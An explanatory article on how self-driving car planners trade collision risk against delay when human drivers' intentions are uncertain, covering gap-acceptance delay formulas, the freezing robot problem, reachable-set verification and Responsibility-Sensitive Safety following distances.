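# Cautious and time-efficient planning for self-driving cars under uncertainty about human drivers

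## How a self-driving car plans around human drivers

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Most of the vehicles around it still have human drivers, and sensors can't detect what those drivers are about to do. Conservative planning, which guards against everything nearby drivers might do, makes the car wait, brake and yield more than it needs to, but a planner that assumes too much about other drivers will eventually cause a crash. Researchers therefore try to keep both collisions and lost time low, and often study whether a planner can reduce one without increasing the other.

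A left turn across oncoming traffic, with no green arrow to hold that traffic back, shows the difficulty. Suppose the self-driving car, which engineers call the ego vehicle, is stopped in the junction in a country that drives on the right. An oncoming car is 40 metres from the point where the two paths would cross, travelling at 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour), so it will get there in about three seconds. The ego vehicle, starting from rest, needs about four seconds to get clear. If the oncoming driver carries straight on, the ego vehicle has to wait. If that driver also means to turn left, the two cars will pass in front of each other without their paths crossing, and the ego vehicle could go now.

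The ego vehicle can measure the other car's position and speed and see whether its indicator is flashing, but it cannot measure whether the driver intends to turn, has noticed the ego vehicle, or is willing to slow down and let it through. Researchers call these hidden facts the driver's internal state. Visible signals are only weak evidence of this state because drivers forget to indicate and other signals are ambiguous. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on improving driving models together with their training data, includes a left-turn example in which an oncoming car flashes its headlights. The recommended answer is to rely on the car's position and movement, since the flash may be a warning rather than an offer to yield.

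### One planning cycle

The ego vehicle's software deals with the turn by running through the same steps many times a second.

Most robotaxi developers combine several kinds of sensor to detect what is around the car, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each one adds. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. The tracking software then links what the sensors detect at one moment to what they detected a moment earlier, so that an oncoming car becomes a single object with a speed and a history.

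The software then forecasts what other road users might do. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes this step at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The system combines the tracked objects and a stored road map into one overhead image with about 60 layers, one of which might record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. From this image, a neural network predicts several possible paths for each road user over about the next eight seconds and assigns each path a probability. In the left-turn example, it might give the oncoming car a 70 per cent chance of going straight and a 30 per cent chance of turning.

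Once it has a forecast, the planner generates candidate paths for the car, such as going now, creeping forward or staying put. At this stage, Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, leaves out any path that a truck could not physically drive, as Bagnell (2024) describes in *AI Alignment*. The planner then scores the remaining paths. The planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) simulates each candidate against its forecast, scores it on obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable, and picks the highest scorer. Aurora learns most of its scoring from recordings of expert human drivers and adds fixed rules for rare cases, such as traffic coming the wrong way on a motorway.

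The car drives only the first fraction of a second of the chosen path before the cycle starts again. Zoox updates its forecasts every tenth of a second. In that time, the oncoming car in the example moves 1.3 metres and may have begun to slow. Replanning lets the self-driving car correct a bad forecast quickly. It also makes waiting seem to have little downside, because each decision to wait commits the car to only a tenth of a second's delay, though forty in a row add up to four seconds.

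These steps need not be separate programs, and many current systems learn forecasting and planning together. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs the next driving action. One reason he gave is that older designs lose information, including about uncertainty, when they pass results from perception to planning. Another is that nobody could write code specifying how early a car should brake, because braking too early is slow, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right timing depends on the situation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model in which one component both predicts other road users' behavior and generates the car's own paths. A separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. In its 2026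 account, Waymo calls that layer non-negotiable, and one of its executives told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Zoox (2026) still lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control as five functions, and also adds an independent collision check.

Each company has a product to promote, and the contrast between them is probably smaller than they suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a Waymo researcher saying that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system rather than how many parts it has. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, reaches much the same view. In any of these designs, the car must act before it knows what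 the oncoming driver will do. If engineers have not written an explicit scoring rule, the training data and rewards determine the balance between caution and speed.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about a human driver is epistemic if the self-driving car could resolve it by watching a little longer, and aleatory if no available observation would remove it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, class uncertainty about a driver's internal state as epistemic, because the driver's movements gradually reveal that state. For example, an oncoming driver who means to turn will usually slow down first. Watching longer would not tell the car exactly how hard that driver will brake, or what an undecided driver will choose, so uncertainty about these is aleatory.

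Papers differ in what they call aleatory and epistemic. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, consider an intersection where an approaching car may turn left or go straight, and where its exact course varies a little within either choice. They treat all of this variability as aleatory, arguing that more data will not reduce it. They reserve "epistemic" for a forecasting model's unfamiliarity with a situation, as when engineers train a model on British roads and deploy it in the Netherlands. The two papers consider different kinds of data. Recording a million more left turns will not reveal what a particular driver is going to do, but watching that driver for one more second might. That extra second matters most to a planner choosing whether to go, so it makes sense to call intention epistemic.

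The car should act differently depending on whether its planner treats an oncoming driver's intention as random or as something it can learn. If the planner can learn it, waiting briefly or edging forward to see whether the driver slows has value beyond avoiding an immediate collision, because it gives the planner information about that intention. A planner that treats the driver's choice as random has no reason to seek that information.

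Both kinds of uncertainty about people differ from uncertainty about the physical scene. A lidar reading may misplace the oncoming car by half a metre, and a parked van may hide a cyclist. Engineers can reduce sensor error with better or additional sensors, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that they can also test sensing efficiently against recorded data. Planning is harder to test that way, because other drivers respond to what the car does, which recorded drivers cannot do. Sunberg and Kochenderfer isolate the human part by assuming in their simulations that the ego vehicle has the exact position and speed of every other car. Even with perfect sensors, the ego vehicle in the junction would still have to plan under uncertainty about the oncoming driver.

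### Measuring safety and lost time

The obvious measure of safety is the number of collisions, preferably sorted by how badly they hurt people. Zoox estimates how many miles its vehicles would drive per collision, per injury and per death, and compares the results with figures for human drivers. But collisions are rare. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the human rate in Michigan at about three crashes per million miles, so a planner could drive for a long time before its collision record showed how safe it was.

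Researchers therefore count events that come before a collision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer mark a situation as unsafe if any car, self-driving or human-driven, has to brake hard to avoid a crash. They use hard braking rather than crashes because the simulated drivers in their study always stop in time. Another measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present course and speed. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another 30 metres ahead has a time to collision of three seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that "almost an accident" tracks real accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

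Time efficiency has several measures too. Delay is the extra time a manoeuvre takes compared with a reference, such as the same turn at an empty junction. Progress is the distance the car covers towards its destination in a given time. A missed manoeuvre is one that the car abandons or fails to complete before a deadline. Cooke and colleagues describe a car that avoids collisions on a motorway but keeps so much distance from other cars that it passes every exit on the way to the airport, and its passenger misses the flight. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulates left turns through dense oncoming traffic, and its measures include average speed, distance travelled and the share of runs that end in deadlock. One of the comparison planners got stuck because it could not predict whether the oncoming cars would yield.

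Academic papers have tended to specify efficiency less carefully than safety. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) calls efficiency the most underspecified property in the academic literature on automated driving, although commercial operators treat it as a basic requirement. When a paper reports that its planner is "efficient", it is worth checking which of these quantities it measured.

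### Trading one against the other

A planner needs some way to compare a quick turn that carries a little risk with a slow one that carries less. A common method is to add the two considerations into a single quantity and choose whatever makes it largest:

efficiency + λ × safety

The number λ (lambda) sets how much safety counts. Engineers who raise it get a more cautious car.

Here are three invented planners, each of which has made the same thousand left turns.

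| Planner | Average delay per turn | Hard-braking events per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds | 12 |
| B | 9 seconds | 3 |
| C | 11 seconds | 8 |

The best planner has the lowest delay + λ × events. In this table, λ is the number of seconds of average delay that engineers will accept to prevent one hard-braking event per thousand turns. Planner A is better when λ is 0.2, with a total of 6.4 against 9.6 for planner B, but B is better when λ is 1, with 12 against 16. The two planners tie when λ is about 0.56.

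Planner C is never the best choice, whatever the value of λ, because B is both quicker and safer. Switching between A and B, in either direction, means giving up some safety or some efficiency. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes for which neither safety nor efficiency can improve without making the other worse. Of these three planners, only A and B are on it.

As Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out, minimizing the weighted sum can miss planners on the Pareto front. A fourth planner with a delay of 7 seconds and 9 hard-braking events would belong on the front, because neither A nor B beats it on both measures. Yet for every λ either A or B has a lower total, so an engineer who only adjusts λ would never find it.

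Measurements of planners can't determine how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a hard-braking event, because that is a value judgment. Researchers can often determine whether one planning method is better than another without making that judgment. Sunberg and Kochenderfer run each method at many values of λ and compare the resulting curves. If one method's curve is better nearly everywhere, that method is better for both cautious and hurried operators. Lowering λ is an easy way to make a car faster, but it increases risk. It is harder and more useful to design a planner that, in terms of the table, has a delay of 4 seconds with only 3 hard-braking events.

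### Why more caution is not always safer

Sunberg and Kochenderfer give a commercial reason not to make λ so large that delay hardly counts: if one company's cars regularly arrive five minutes later than a competitor's, some riders will switch. That is a plausible guess about consumers. Two other reasons concern safety itself.

No value of λ guarantees complete safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and they show that a car in traffic may have no such action. For example, if a car is surrounded by other cars, one of them can swerve into it whatever it does. In the left turn, an ego vehicle waiting in the junction can still be in the way of an oncoming driver who drifts across the centre line. A planner that required absolute safety would have to reject waiting along with every other action. Designers therefore have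 to aim for a weaker goal, such as making unsafe situations unlikely or ensuring that the ego vehicle never causes a crash.

Extreme caution can also create danger. Other drivers expect a self-driving car to behave roughly as a person would, and they plan around it accordingly. A driver behind it may see a wide gap in the oncoming traffic, assume the car will take it, and start to move while the car is still waiting. Sunberg and Kochenderfer warn that caution untypical of human drivers can be unsafe, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. Neither paper measures the effect, so its size on real roads remains an empirical question.

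In simulation, driving software that is usually too hesitant can still crash. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 91 simulated left-turn cases, running each case three times. In about 66 per cent of the results, the software was "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five grades, in the phase before the paths crossed. Another 2.6 per cent ended in a collision, and the system failed the test. The researchers deliberately included many risky cases, so 2.6 per cent is not an estimate of the crash rate on the road, and Autoware may well drive worse than commercial systems. The figures also don't show that hesitation caused the crashes, because the study grades caution only in runs without a collision. Still, the software misjudged some turns badly enough to crash, and a higher λ would not obviously have fixed that.

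## How uncertainty about other drivers becomes delay

A self-driving car loses time when its planner cannot predict what other drivers will do. If an oncoming driver might speed up or slow down, the planner allows for both, so it rejects gaps in the traffic that would have been long enough. In dense traffic, the car can also get stuck because its planner assumes that nobody will react to the car, a problem that has less to do with uncertainty.

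### From an uncertain forecast to a longer gap

Suppose the planner knows an oncoming car's exact position and speed, and assumes only that the driver will speed up or slow down at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Over t seconds, a constant acceleration a moves a car ½at² metres from where it would have been at a steady speed, which is t² metres when a = 2. The forecast could be wrong by up to 1 metre in either direction after one second, 4 metres after two and 16 metres after four. A half-metre sensor error in the car's position would still add only half a metre after four seconds.

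In the left-turn example, the oncoming car reaches the crossing point in 3.1 seconds at a steady speed, 2.6 seconds if the driver accelerates as hard as the planner allows for, and 5 seconds if the driver brakes that hard.

Now suppose that car passes, and the planner checks whether the ego vehicle, which needs four seconds to get clear, can go before the next one. At a steady 13 metres per second, the next car covers 52 metres in that time, so a four-second gap is enough. If its driver might accelerate, it could cover 68 metres, and the planner needs a gap of 5.2 seconds. A safety buffer of 10 metres raises that to 6 seconds. If the planner also allows for a slow start, so that the turn might take five seconds, the distance becomes 100 metres and the gap 7.7 seconds. Together these allowances nearly double the gap, although each is reasonable on its own.

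Some of this room is needed only for behavior that will hardly ever happen. For example, a driver who accelerated for all five seconds would be going about 50 miles per hour on a 30 mile-per-hour street. A car's reachable set is all the positions it could occupy under a given set of limits. Tighter limits shrink this set and shorten the gap.

The ego vehicle cannot wait for this uncertainty to shrink, because it has to commit to crossing while the next car is still several seconds away. By the time it can be nearly certain where that car will be, the gap has gone, and the motion of the car behind is just as uncertain.

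### From a longer gap to a longer wait

Traffic engineers have had a formula for this wait since 1936, when W. F. Adams worked out how long a pedestrian waits to cross a stream of cars. If q is the flow of cars per second and τ (tau) is the gap required in seconds, then

mean wait = (e^(qτ) − qτ − 1) / q

The formula assumes that cars arrive at random, so the time until the next car does not depend on when the last one passed. At 1,200 cars an hour, q is one third and the average gap is three seconds. The chance that a gap is longer than τ is e^(−qτ), which is 26 per cent for four seconds, 14 per cent for six and 7 per cent for eight. A car that needs four seconds therefore rejects an average of 2.8 gaps, counting the remainder of the gap in progress when it arrives, while a car that needs eight seconds rejects 13.4. The rejected gaps average 1.6 seconds for the first car and 2.4 for the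 second. Multiplying the number of rejected gaps by their average length gives a mean wait of about 4 seconds for a car that needs four seconds, 13 for one that needs six and 32 for one that needs eight.

So doubling the required gap makes the wait about seven times as long. The added delay depends heavily on traffic. At 600 cars an hour, the same change raises the mean wait from about 2 seconds to about 9, which few passengers would mind.

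Real cars, however, do not arrive at random. Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, points out that drivers keep about two seconds apart and tend to travel in bunches, so Adams' formula should do poorly at higher flows. His replacement includes both effects and requires an average bunch size. He gives one relationship for estimating that size when traffic has had plenty of room to overtake and another for when it has not. At 1,200 cars an hour, these give average bunches of three and seven cars, respectively. Cowan starts timing a gap two seconds after the last car passes, so the figures below use his formula converted to gaps between one car and the next.

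| Gap required | Mean wait, random arrivals | Mean wait, bunches of 3 | Mean wait, bunches of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 13 seconds | 24 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 32 seconds | 55 seconds | 31 seconds |

Waiting for an eight-second gap instead of a four-second one adds 28 seconds of delay when traffic arrives at random, 45 when it arrives in short bunches and about 18 when it arrives in long ones. Long bunches leave fewer breaks in the traffic, but the breaks are longer, so a cautious car can use more of them. The random-arrivals formula is easy to work with and correctly shows that requiring a longer gap increases delay, but it is unsuitable for predicting the delay at a particular junction.

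These waits also assume that no cars are queuing ahead. *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, a chapter by Troutbeck and Brilon in a US highway agency's handbook, treats Adams' figure as the minimum delay and adds to it as a queue builds up. It also gives a formula for how many cars can cross per hour. If queued cars follow each other into a long gap at three-second intervals, about 500 cars an hour can cross this traffic from a lane where every driver needs a four-second gap. If every driver needs eight seconds, the number falls to about 130, a drop that a single cautious car would not cause.

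### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described an extreme form of delay in small robots that move through crowds. They found that once the surroundings became complex enough, existing planners judged every way forward unsafe, and the robot stopped or made unnecessary detours. They called this the freezing robot problem.

One explanation is that forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach. A simple planner forecasts each person separately, assumes that everyone keeps walking at their present velocity, and widens the forecast at each future time step. After a few seconds, the forecasts can cover the whole floor. Trautman calls this an "uncertainty explosion" in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013). Other researchers had tried to prevent it by improving models of how individuals walk or by holding the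 uncertainty at a fixed low level.

Trautman argues that better forecasts of individuals can raise the crowd density at which a robot freezes, but cannot prevent it from freezing. Suppose the robot has a perfect forecast of where each person will walk, and it chooses the path that minimizes length plus a penalty for hitting anyone. As more people are added to the same room, the robot has to fit into whatever floor their fixed paths leave free, so this total goes up even for its best path. With enough people, there is no acceptable path left. Uncertainty makes the problem worse because the robot then has to allow more floor for each person.

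His simplest example is a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. A planner that predicts their movements perfectly sends the robot around the whole row, or stops it if there is no way around. A person in the robot's place would usually walk straight on, and two people in the row would move apart.

The "perfect" forecasts correctly predict what people would do if they ignored the robot. A forecast that included their response to the robot moving towards them would show the two people moving apart and opening a path. Trautman's argument therefore applies to forecasts in which people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does. He also claims in his thesis that individual uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing, which is too strong outside dense crowds. He accepts that limiting the uncertainty works when the crowd is sparse enough, and in the left-turn calculation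 uncertainty produces nearly all of the extra delay.

If people react to the robot, the planner has to model their reaction. Trautman uses a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each complete combination of robot and human paths. He rejects the option of forecasting what people will do given the robot's path and assuming that they will always give way, because it would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot.

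To score one combination, the planner starts with how likely each path is by itself, given where that person has been walking and might be going. It treats the robot as one more member of the crowd with a destination of its own. It multiplies these probabilities together, and then multiplies the result by a further factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two people, h is set from how closely people pass each other, and α (alpha) is a number just below 1. When two people are far apart, the factor is almost 1 and has little effect. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.4 when they are a distance h apart and 0.01 when they are in the same place, so a single collision makes a whole combination very unlikely. The planner searches for the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own part of it.

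With the row of people, a combination in which everyone walks straight on includes a collision and scores badly. One in which two people each drift a little to the side and the robot passes between them scores much better, so the robot starts to follow it. If the two people do not drift, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them instead.

### The cafeteria experiment

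Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The customers' behaviour was unscripted, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot. Because people had failed to notice an earlier version in dense crowds, the researchers made the robot about as bulky as a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

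They completed 488 runs with four planners and, for comparison, with people driving the robot by remote control.

| Control method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative planner, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
| Cooperative planner, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | None |
| Human remote control | 85 | None |

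A run counted as unsafe if Trautman had to stop the robot because it came within a metre of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent.

The planners in the first and third rows used the same detailed forecasts of individuals, but the one without a model of cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often. The second planner had cruder forecasts of where people were going, yet it was still unsafe less than half as often as the noncooperative one. In this crowd, modelling cooperation improved safety more than better individual forecasts did.

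When the noncooperative planner found no way through the crowd, the robot tended to creep along the walls rather than stop, and it could not steer accurately enough to do that safely. The reactive planner could only drive straight ahead, and ten times a second it chose the highest speed that kept the estimated chance of a collision below a threshold. The researchers tuned it to be as aggressive as possible while always staying safe, but it froze when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre and waited for people to leave. The better cooperative planner crossed most crowds nearly as quickly as the human operators did. The reactive planner's failure is weaker evidence for cooperation than the noncooperative planner's, because a robot that cannot steer would struggle in a crowd however it modelled people.

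The threefold difference is probably also too large, because the noncooperative planner met denser crowds. Trautman's thesis gives the counts at each crowd density, and 46 per cent of the noncooperative planner's runs fell in the denser bands, against 19 per cent for the better cooperative planner. Reweighting the counts to give both planners the same mix of densities lowers the ratio to between 2 and 2.5, which is still a big effect. Trautman also judged himself which runs were unsafe, and an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which may have changed how people behaved around it. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners that could steer became unreliable.

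Later work by Trautman and Patel (2020), *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, lists several other studies that reproduced the freezing problem, but warns that simulated people get out of the way too easily. One of their planners had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 per cent of runs against recordings of real pedestrians. Recorded pedestrians never make room for the robot, however, so the planner's true safety is probably somewhere between the two results.

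A planner can also avoid some freezing without relying on people to cooperate. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) designed *Frozone* to predict which pedestrians are about to close in on the robot, mark out the area where it would get stuck, and steer it away beforehand. In challenging scenarios, this cut freezing by more than 80 per cent compared with earlier methods. They designed it for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and they accept that beyond a certain density, completely avoiding freezing is hard unless people cooperate.

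### From a crowd to a road

Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes turning left without a green arrow as finding a gap in traffic and perhaps negotiating with other drivers without words. The waiting-time formula covers only finding a gap, while the freezing robot problem is mostly about negotiation. How much of the cafeteria result applies to cars therefore depends on whether the traffic requires negotiation or only finding a gap.

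Better forecasts can greatly reduce delay when traffic has usable gaps, so the perfect-forecast argument mostly fails there. People crossing a cafeteria in every direction can fill the floor, but cars on a road follow one another along a lane, and at moderate flows there is sometimes enough time between them. With an exact forecast of the next oncoming car's motion, the planner could accept any gap longer than four seconds instead of requiring six. If cars arrived randomly at 1,200 an hour, its mean wait would fall from 13 seconds to 4, without other drivers having to do anything.

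A dense queue is much more like the cafeteria. If cars pass every two or three seconds with no longer breaks, a turn that takes four seconds has no gap to use, even with perfect forecasts. Human drivers get through because somebody eventually slows down for them. A planner that treats the other cars' paths as fixed can end up waiting until the traffic changes. One of the planners in the simulated left turns described earlier deadlocked this way. Driving methods that model how humans respond are meant to solve this problem.

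Roads also have rules about who gives way. Trautman and Patel describe a crowd as having "no flow rules", and nobody in a cafeteria has priority. Troutbeck and Brilon rank the streams of traffic at a junction by priority, and each stream must yield to those above it. A car turning left across oncoming traffic must give way, so an oncoming driver has no duty to make room. The ego vehicle can assume that driver will carry on regardless, which is close to what the law expects. Priority therefore removes some of the uncertainty, but it also lets the other driver refuse to cooperate.

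Being wrong about cooperation is far more dangerous on a road than in a cafeteria. The cafeteria robot could test whether people would make room by moving towards them, because at 0.3 metres per second it could stop almost at once. A car at 13 metres per second that brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, needs more than three seconds and 21 metres to stop, before counting the driver's reaction time. A person on foot can also sidestep, while a driver in a lane can often do little except change speed. The ego vehicle can still creep forward to signal that it plans to go, but it cannot safely drive into the path of an oncoming car on the assumption that the other driver will probably brake.

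Human drivers respond to a self-driving car, but not always by making room. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings released by Waymo to compare how closely drivers cut in front of its cars and in front of human-driven ones. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.6 metres in front of a human-driven one. Drivers also cut in at higher speeds in front of the Waymo cars, but the difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared events at similar speeds. The researchers suggest that drivers have learned to expect these cars to be cautious. That is plausible, although the recordings cannot show why a driver chose a particular gap.

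If the explanation is right, a cautious car can cause some of its own delay. When it leaves a long gap, another driver may move in, and the car must then slow down to open the gap again. In simulated tests of the open-source Autoware software, Liu and colleagues found that it overreacted in 81 per cent of cases where a car cut in ahead. Neither study measured how much time a car loses this way over a whole trip.

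## Planning for the worst the other driver could do

Some planners work out everywhere an oncoming car could be and keep the self-driving car out of that whole area, rather than predicting how hard the other driver will accelerate or brake. The two cars cannot collide as long as the other driver stays within the limits engineers have assumed. Avoiding the whole area can delay the self-driving car a lot, depending mainly on those limits.

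### Computing and checking a reachable set

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, start with every position and speed the other car might have now, given sensor error. They let it accelerate, brake and steer in any way the limits allow, and follow all of these movements forward in time. The car's reachable set at a given moment contains every state it could be in. Adding the car's length and width turns this set into the area of road the car might be covering. The method may overestimate this area by including places the car cannot reach, but it never omits a place the car can reach.

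To check a path, the planner computes the area that the ego vehicle would cover at each moment, with an allowance for how imprecisely it follows its plan. The path passes if this area never overlaps the area that the other vehicle could reach at the same moment. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated this check in test drives of an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) applies the check to vehicles that the sensors cannot see, starting from every state that a hidden vehicle might be in.

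In their tests, Pek and colleagues let other vehicles accelerate or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, which is close to full braking on a dry road. Within that limit, the oncoming car in the left-turn example, starting at 13 metres per second, could do the following:

| Time from now | Shortest distance it could cover | Longest distance it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 metres | 17 metres |
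| 2 seconds | 11 metres | 42 metres |
| 3 seconds | 11 metres | 75 metres |
| 4 seconds | 11 metres | 116 metres |

The crossing point is 40 metres away, so it enters the set after 1.9 seconds and then stays in it, because the driver could also stop there. The ego vehicle needs four seconds to get clear, so it waits. It could go ahead of the next car only if that car were at least 116 metres away, a gap of 8.9 seconds. If cars arrive at random at 1,200 an hour, the mean wait for such a gap is 47 seconds.

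A driver who accelerated that hard for four seconds would be going about 100 miles per hour, so Pek and colleagues also assume that other drivers do not reverse, do not move into a lane that runs the other way, and stop accelerating once they reach a set speed. If that speed is 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), the next car can cover only 60 metres in four seconds. The required gap falls to 4.6 seconds and the mean wait to about 6 seconds.

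Even with such limits, the sets soon take up a lot of road, because drivers can change lane as well as speed. Pek and colleagues warn that over a long planning period the sets may block the whole drivable area. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) points out that this check also ignores the ego vehicle's ability to react. It requires a path that would be safe even if the ego vehicle followed all of it without responding to the other driver. In practice the car will see what the other driver does and can adjust.

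### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted to base the limits on what drivers can reasonably expect of one another. Human drivers do not prepare for everything that others could physically do, because that would make driving impossible. The law requires them only to take reasonable care. With Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the researchers tried to express that standard in formulas.

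Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rests on five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, and should be careful where the view is limited. Right of way "is given, not taken", so a green light does not entitle anyone to drive into a car stuck in the junction. A driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so. A car that follows these rules should never cause a crash.

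The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes suddenly, at no more than b_max. The car behind takes a response time ρ (rho) to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 before it begins to brake. By then its speed is v_r + a·ρ, so it needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car stops in v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car has to begin far enough back to make up the difference:

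distance = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or at the end.

The table assumes both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The last row also assumes that each car is five metres long and that every car in the lane keeps the same distance from the car ahead.

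| | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 12.8 metres | 12.8 metres |
| Rear car, while braking | 84.5 metres | 56.3 metres |
| Front car, while braking | 39.1 metres | 39.1 metres |
| Required distance | 58.2 metres | 30.0 metres |
| Cars per lane per hour | 1,420 | 2,570 |

Changing only how hard the car is assumed to brake nearly halves the following distance and raises the lane's capacity by 80 per cent. Human drivers who keep two seconds apart, as Cowan's traffic model assumes, would give a capacity of 1,800 cars an hour. An RSS car can therefore obstruct traffic either more or less than a human driver does, depending on how hard its engineers are willing to say it will brake.

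The number b_min is the deceleration that the ego vehicle is guaranteed to reach when it brakes. If b_min is set to 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, the car follows at 30 metres when it needs 58. In the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 15 metres per second, or 34 miles per hour. The number b_max is the hardest that the driver in front is assumed to brake. If the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² but the driver in front brakes at 10 instead of the assumed 8, the worst-case impact is at about 22 miles per hour.

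Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger b_max makes the assumption safer but the driving more defensive. If b_max is infinite, the car has to treat everything in front as standing still, which would mean a distance of 69 metres in the second column. They argue that regulators should choose the values. They also expect that a robotic car can use a larger b_min and a shorter response time than a human driver, so automation could save time here without extra risk.

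*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that, given the values, RSS is both safe and optimal in the direction of travel. The calculation also takes little compute, because the ego vehicle can work out its response to each other car separately and then follow the strictest one.

### RSS at the left turn

At a junction, RSS permits more than a reachable-set check does, because a car without priority may enter as long as the driver with priority can still stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this will be crucial in dense traffic. They consider it over-cautious to define being careful as never affecting anyone else.

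An oncoming car travelling at 13 metres per second could need 42 metres to stop if its driver takes one second to react, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that second, and then brakes at 4. The oncoming car in the example is 40 metres away, which is 2 metres too close, so the ego vehicle must wait. If the other car were 45 metres away, the ego vehicle could go, even though it needs four seconds and the other car would arrive in three and a half.

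That gap is shorter than even a planner with a perfect forecast would need to avoid disturbing the other driver, and it depends on the other driver looking up and braking. A car turning left is supposed to give way, so a good planner must check more than whether a turn passes the RSS test. RSS works better as a minimum requirement for every plan, with another part of the planner deciding how much to impose on people.

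RSS does not use the probability that the oncoming driver is also turning left. When another car's route is unknown, the ego vehicle must respond properly to every route it might take. The required response is the same whether the chance of a left turn is 30 or 90 per cent, until the driver's movements rule out going straight.

### Keeping a safe stop in reserve

The ego vehicle does not need to know that its whole plan is safe. It needs to know that it can still get out of the plan. Pek and colleagues build their planner around this idea, in a cycle that repeats as the car drives:

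1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, usually on the assumption that other cars will carry on at the same speed.
2. The safety software takes only the first part of that path and attaches an emergency manoeuvre to the end of it, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It checks this combination against the reachable sets of the other vehicles. If there is no overlap, the car drives the first part.
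4. Before the car gets to the point where the emergency manoeuvre would begin, the software looks for a new one further along. If it cannot find one, the car carries out the manoeuvre that it has already checked.

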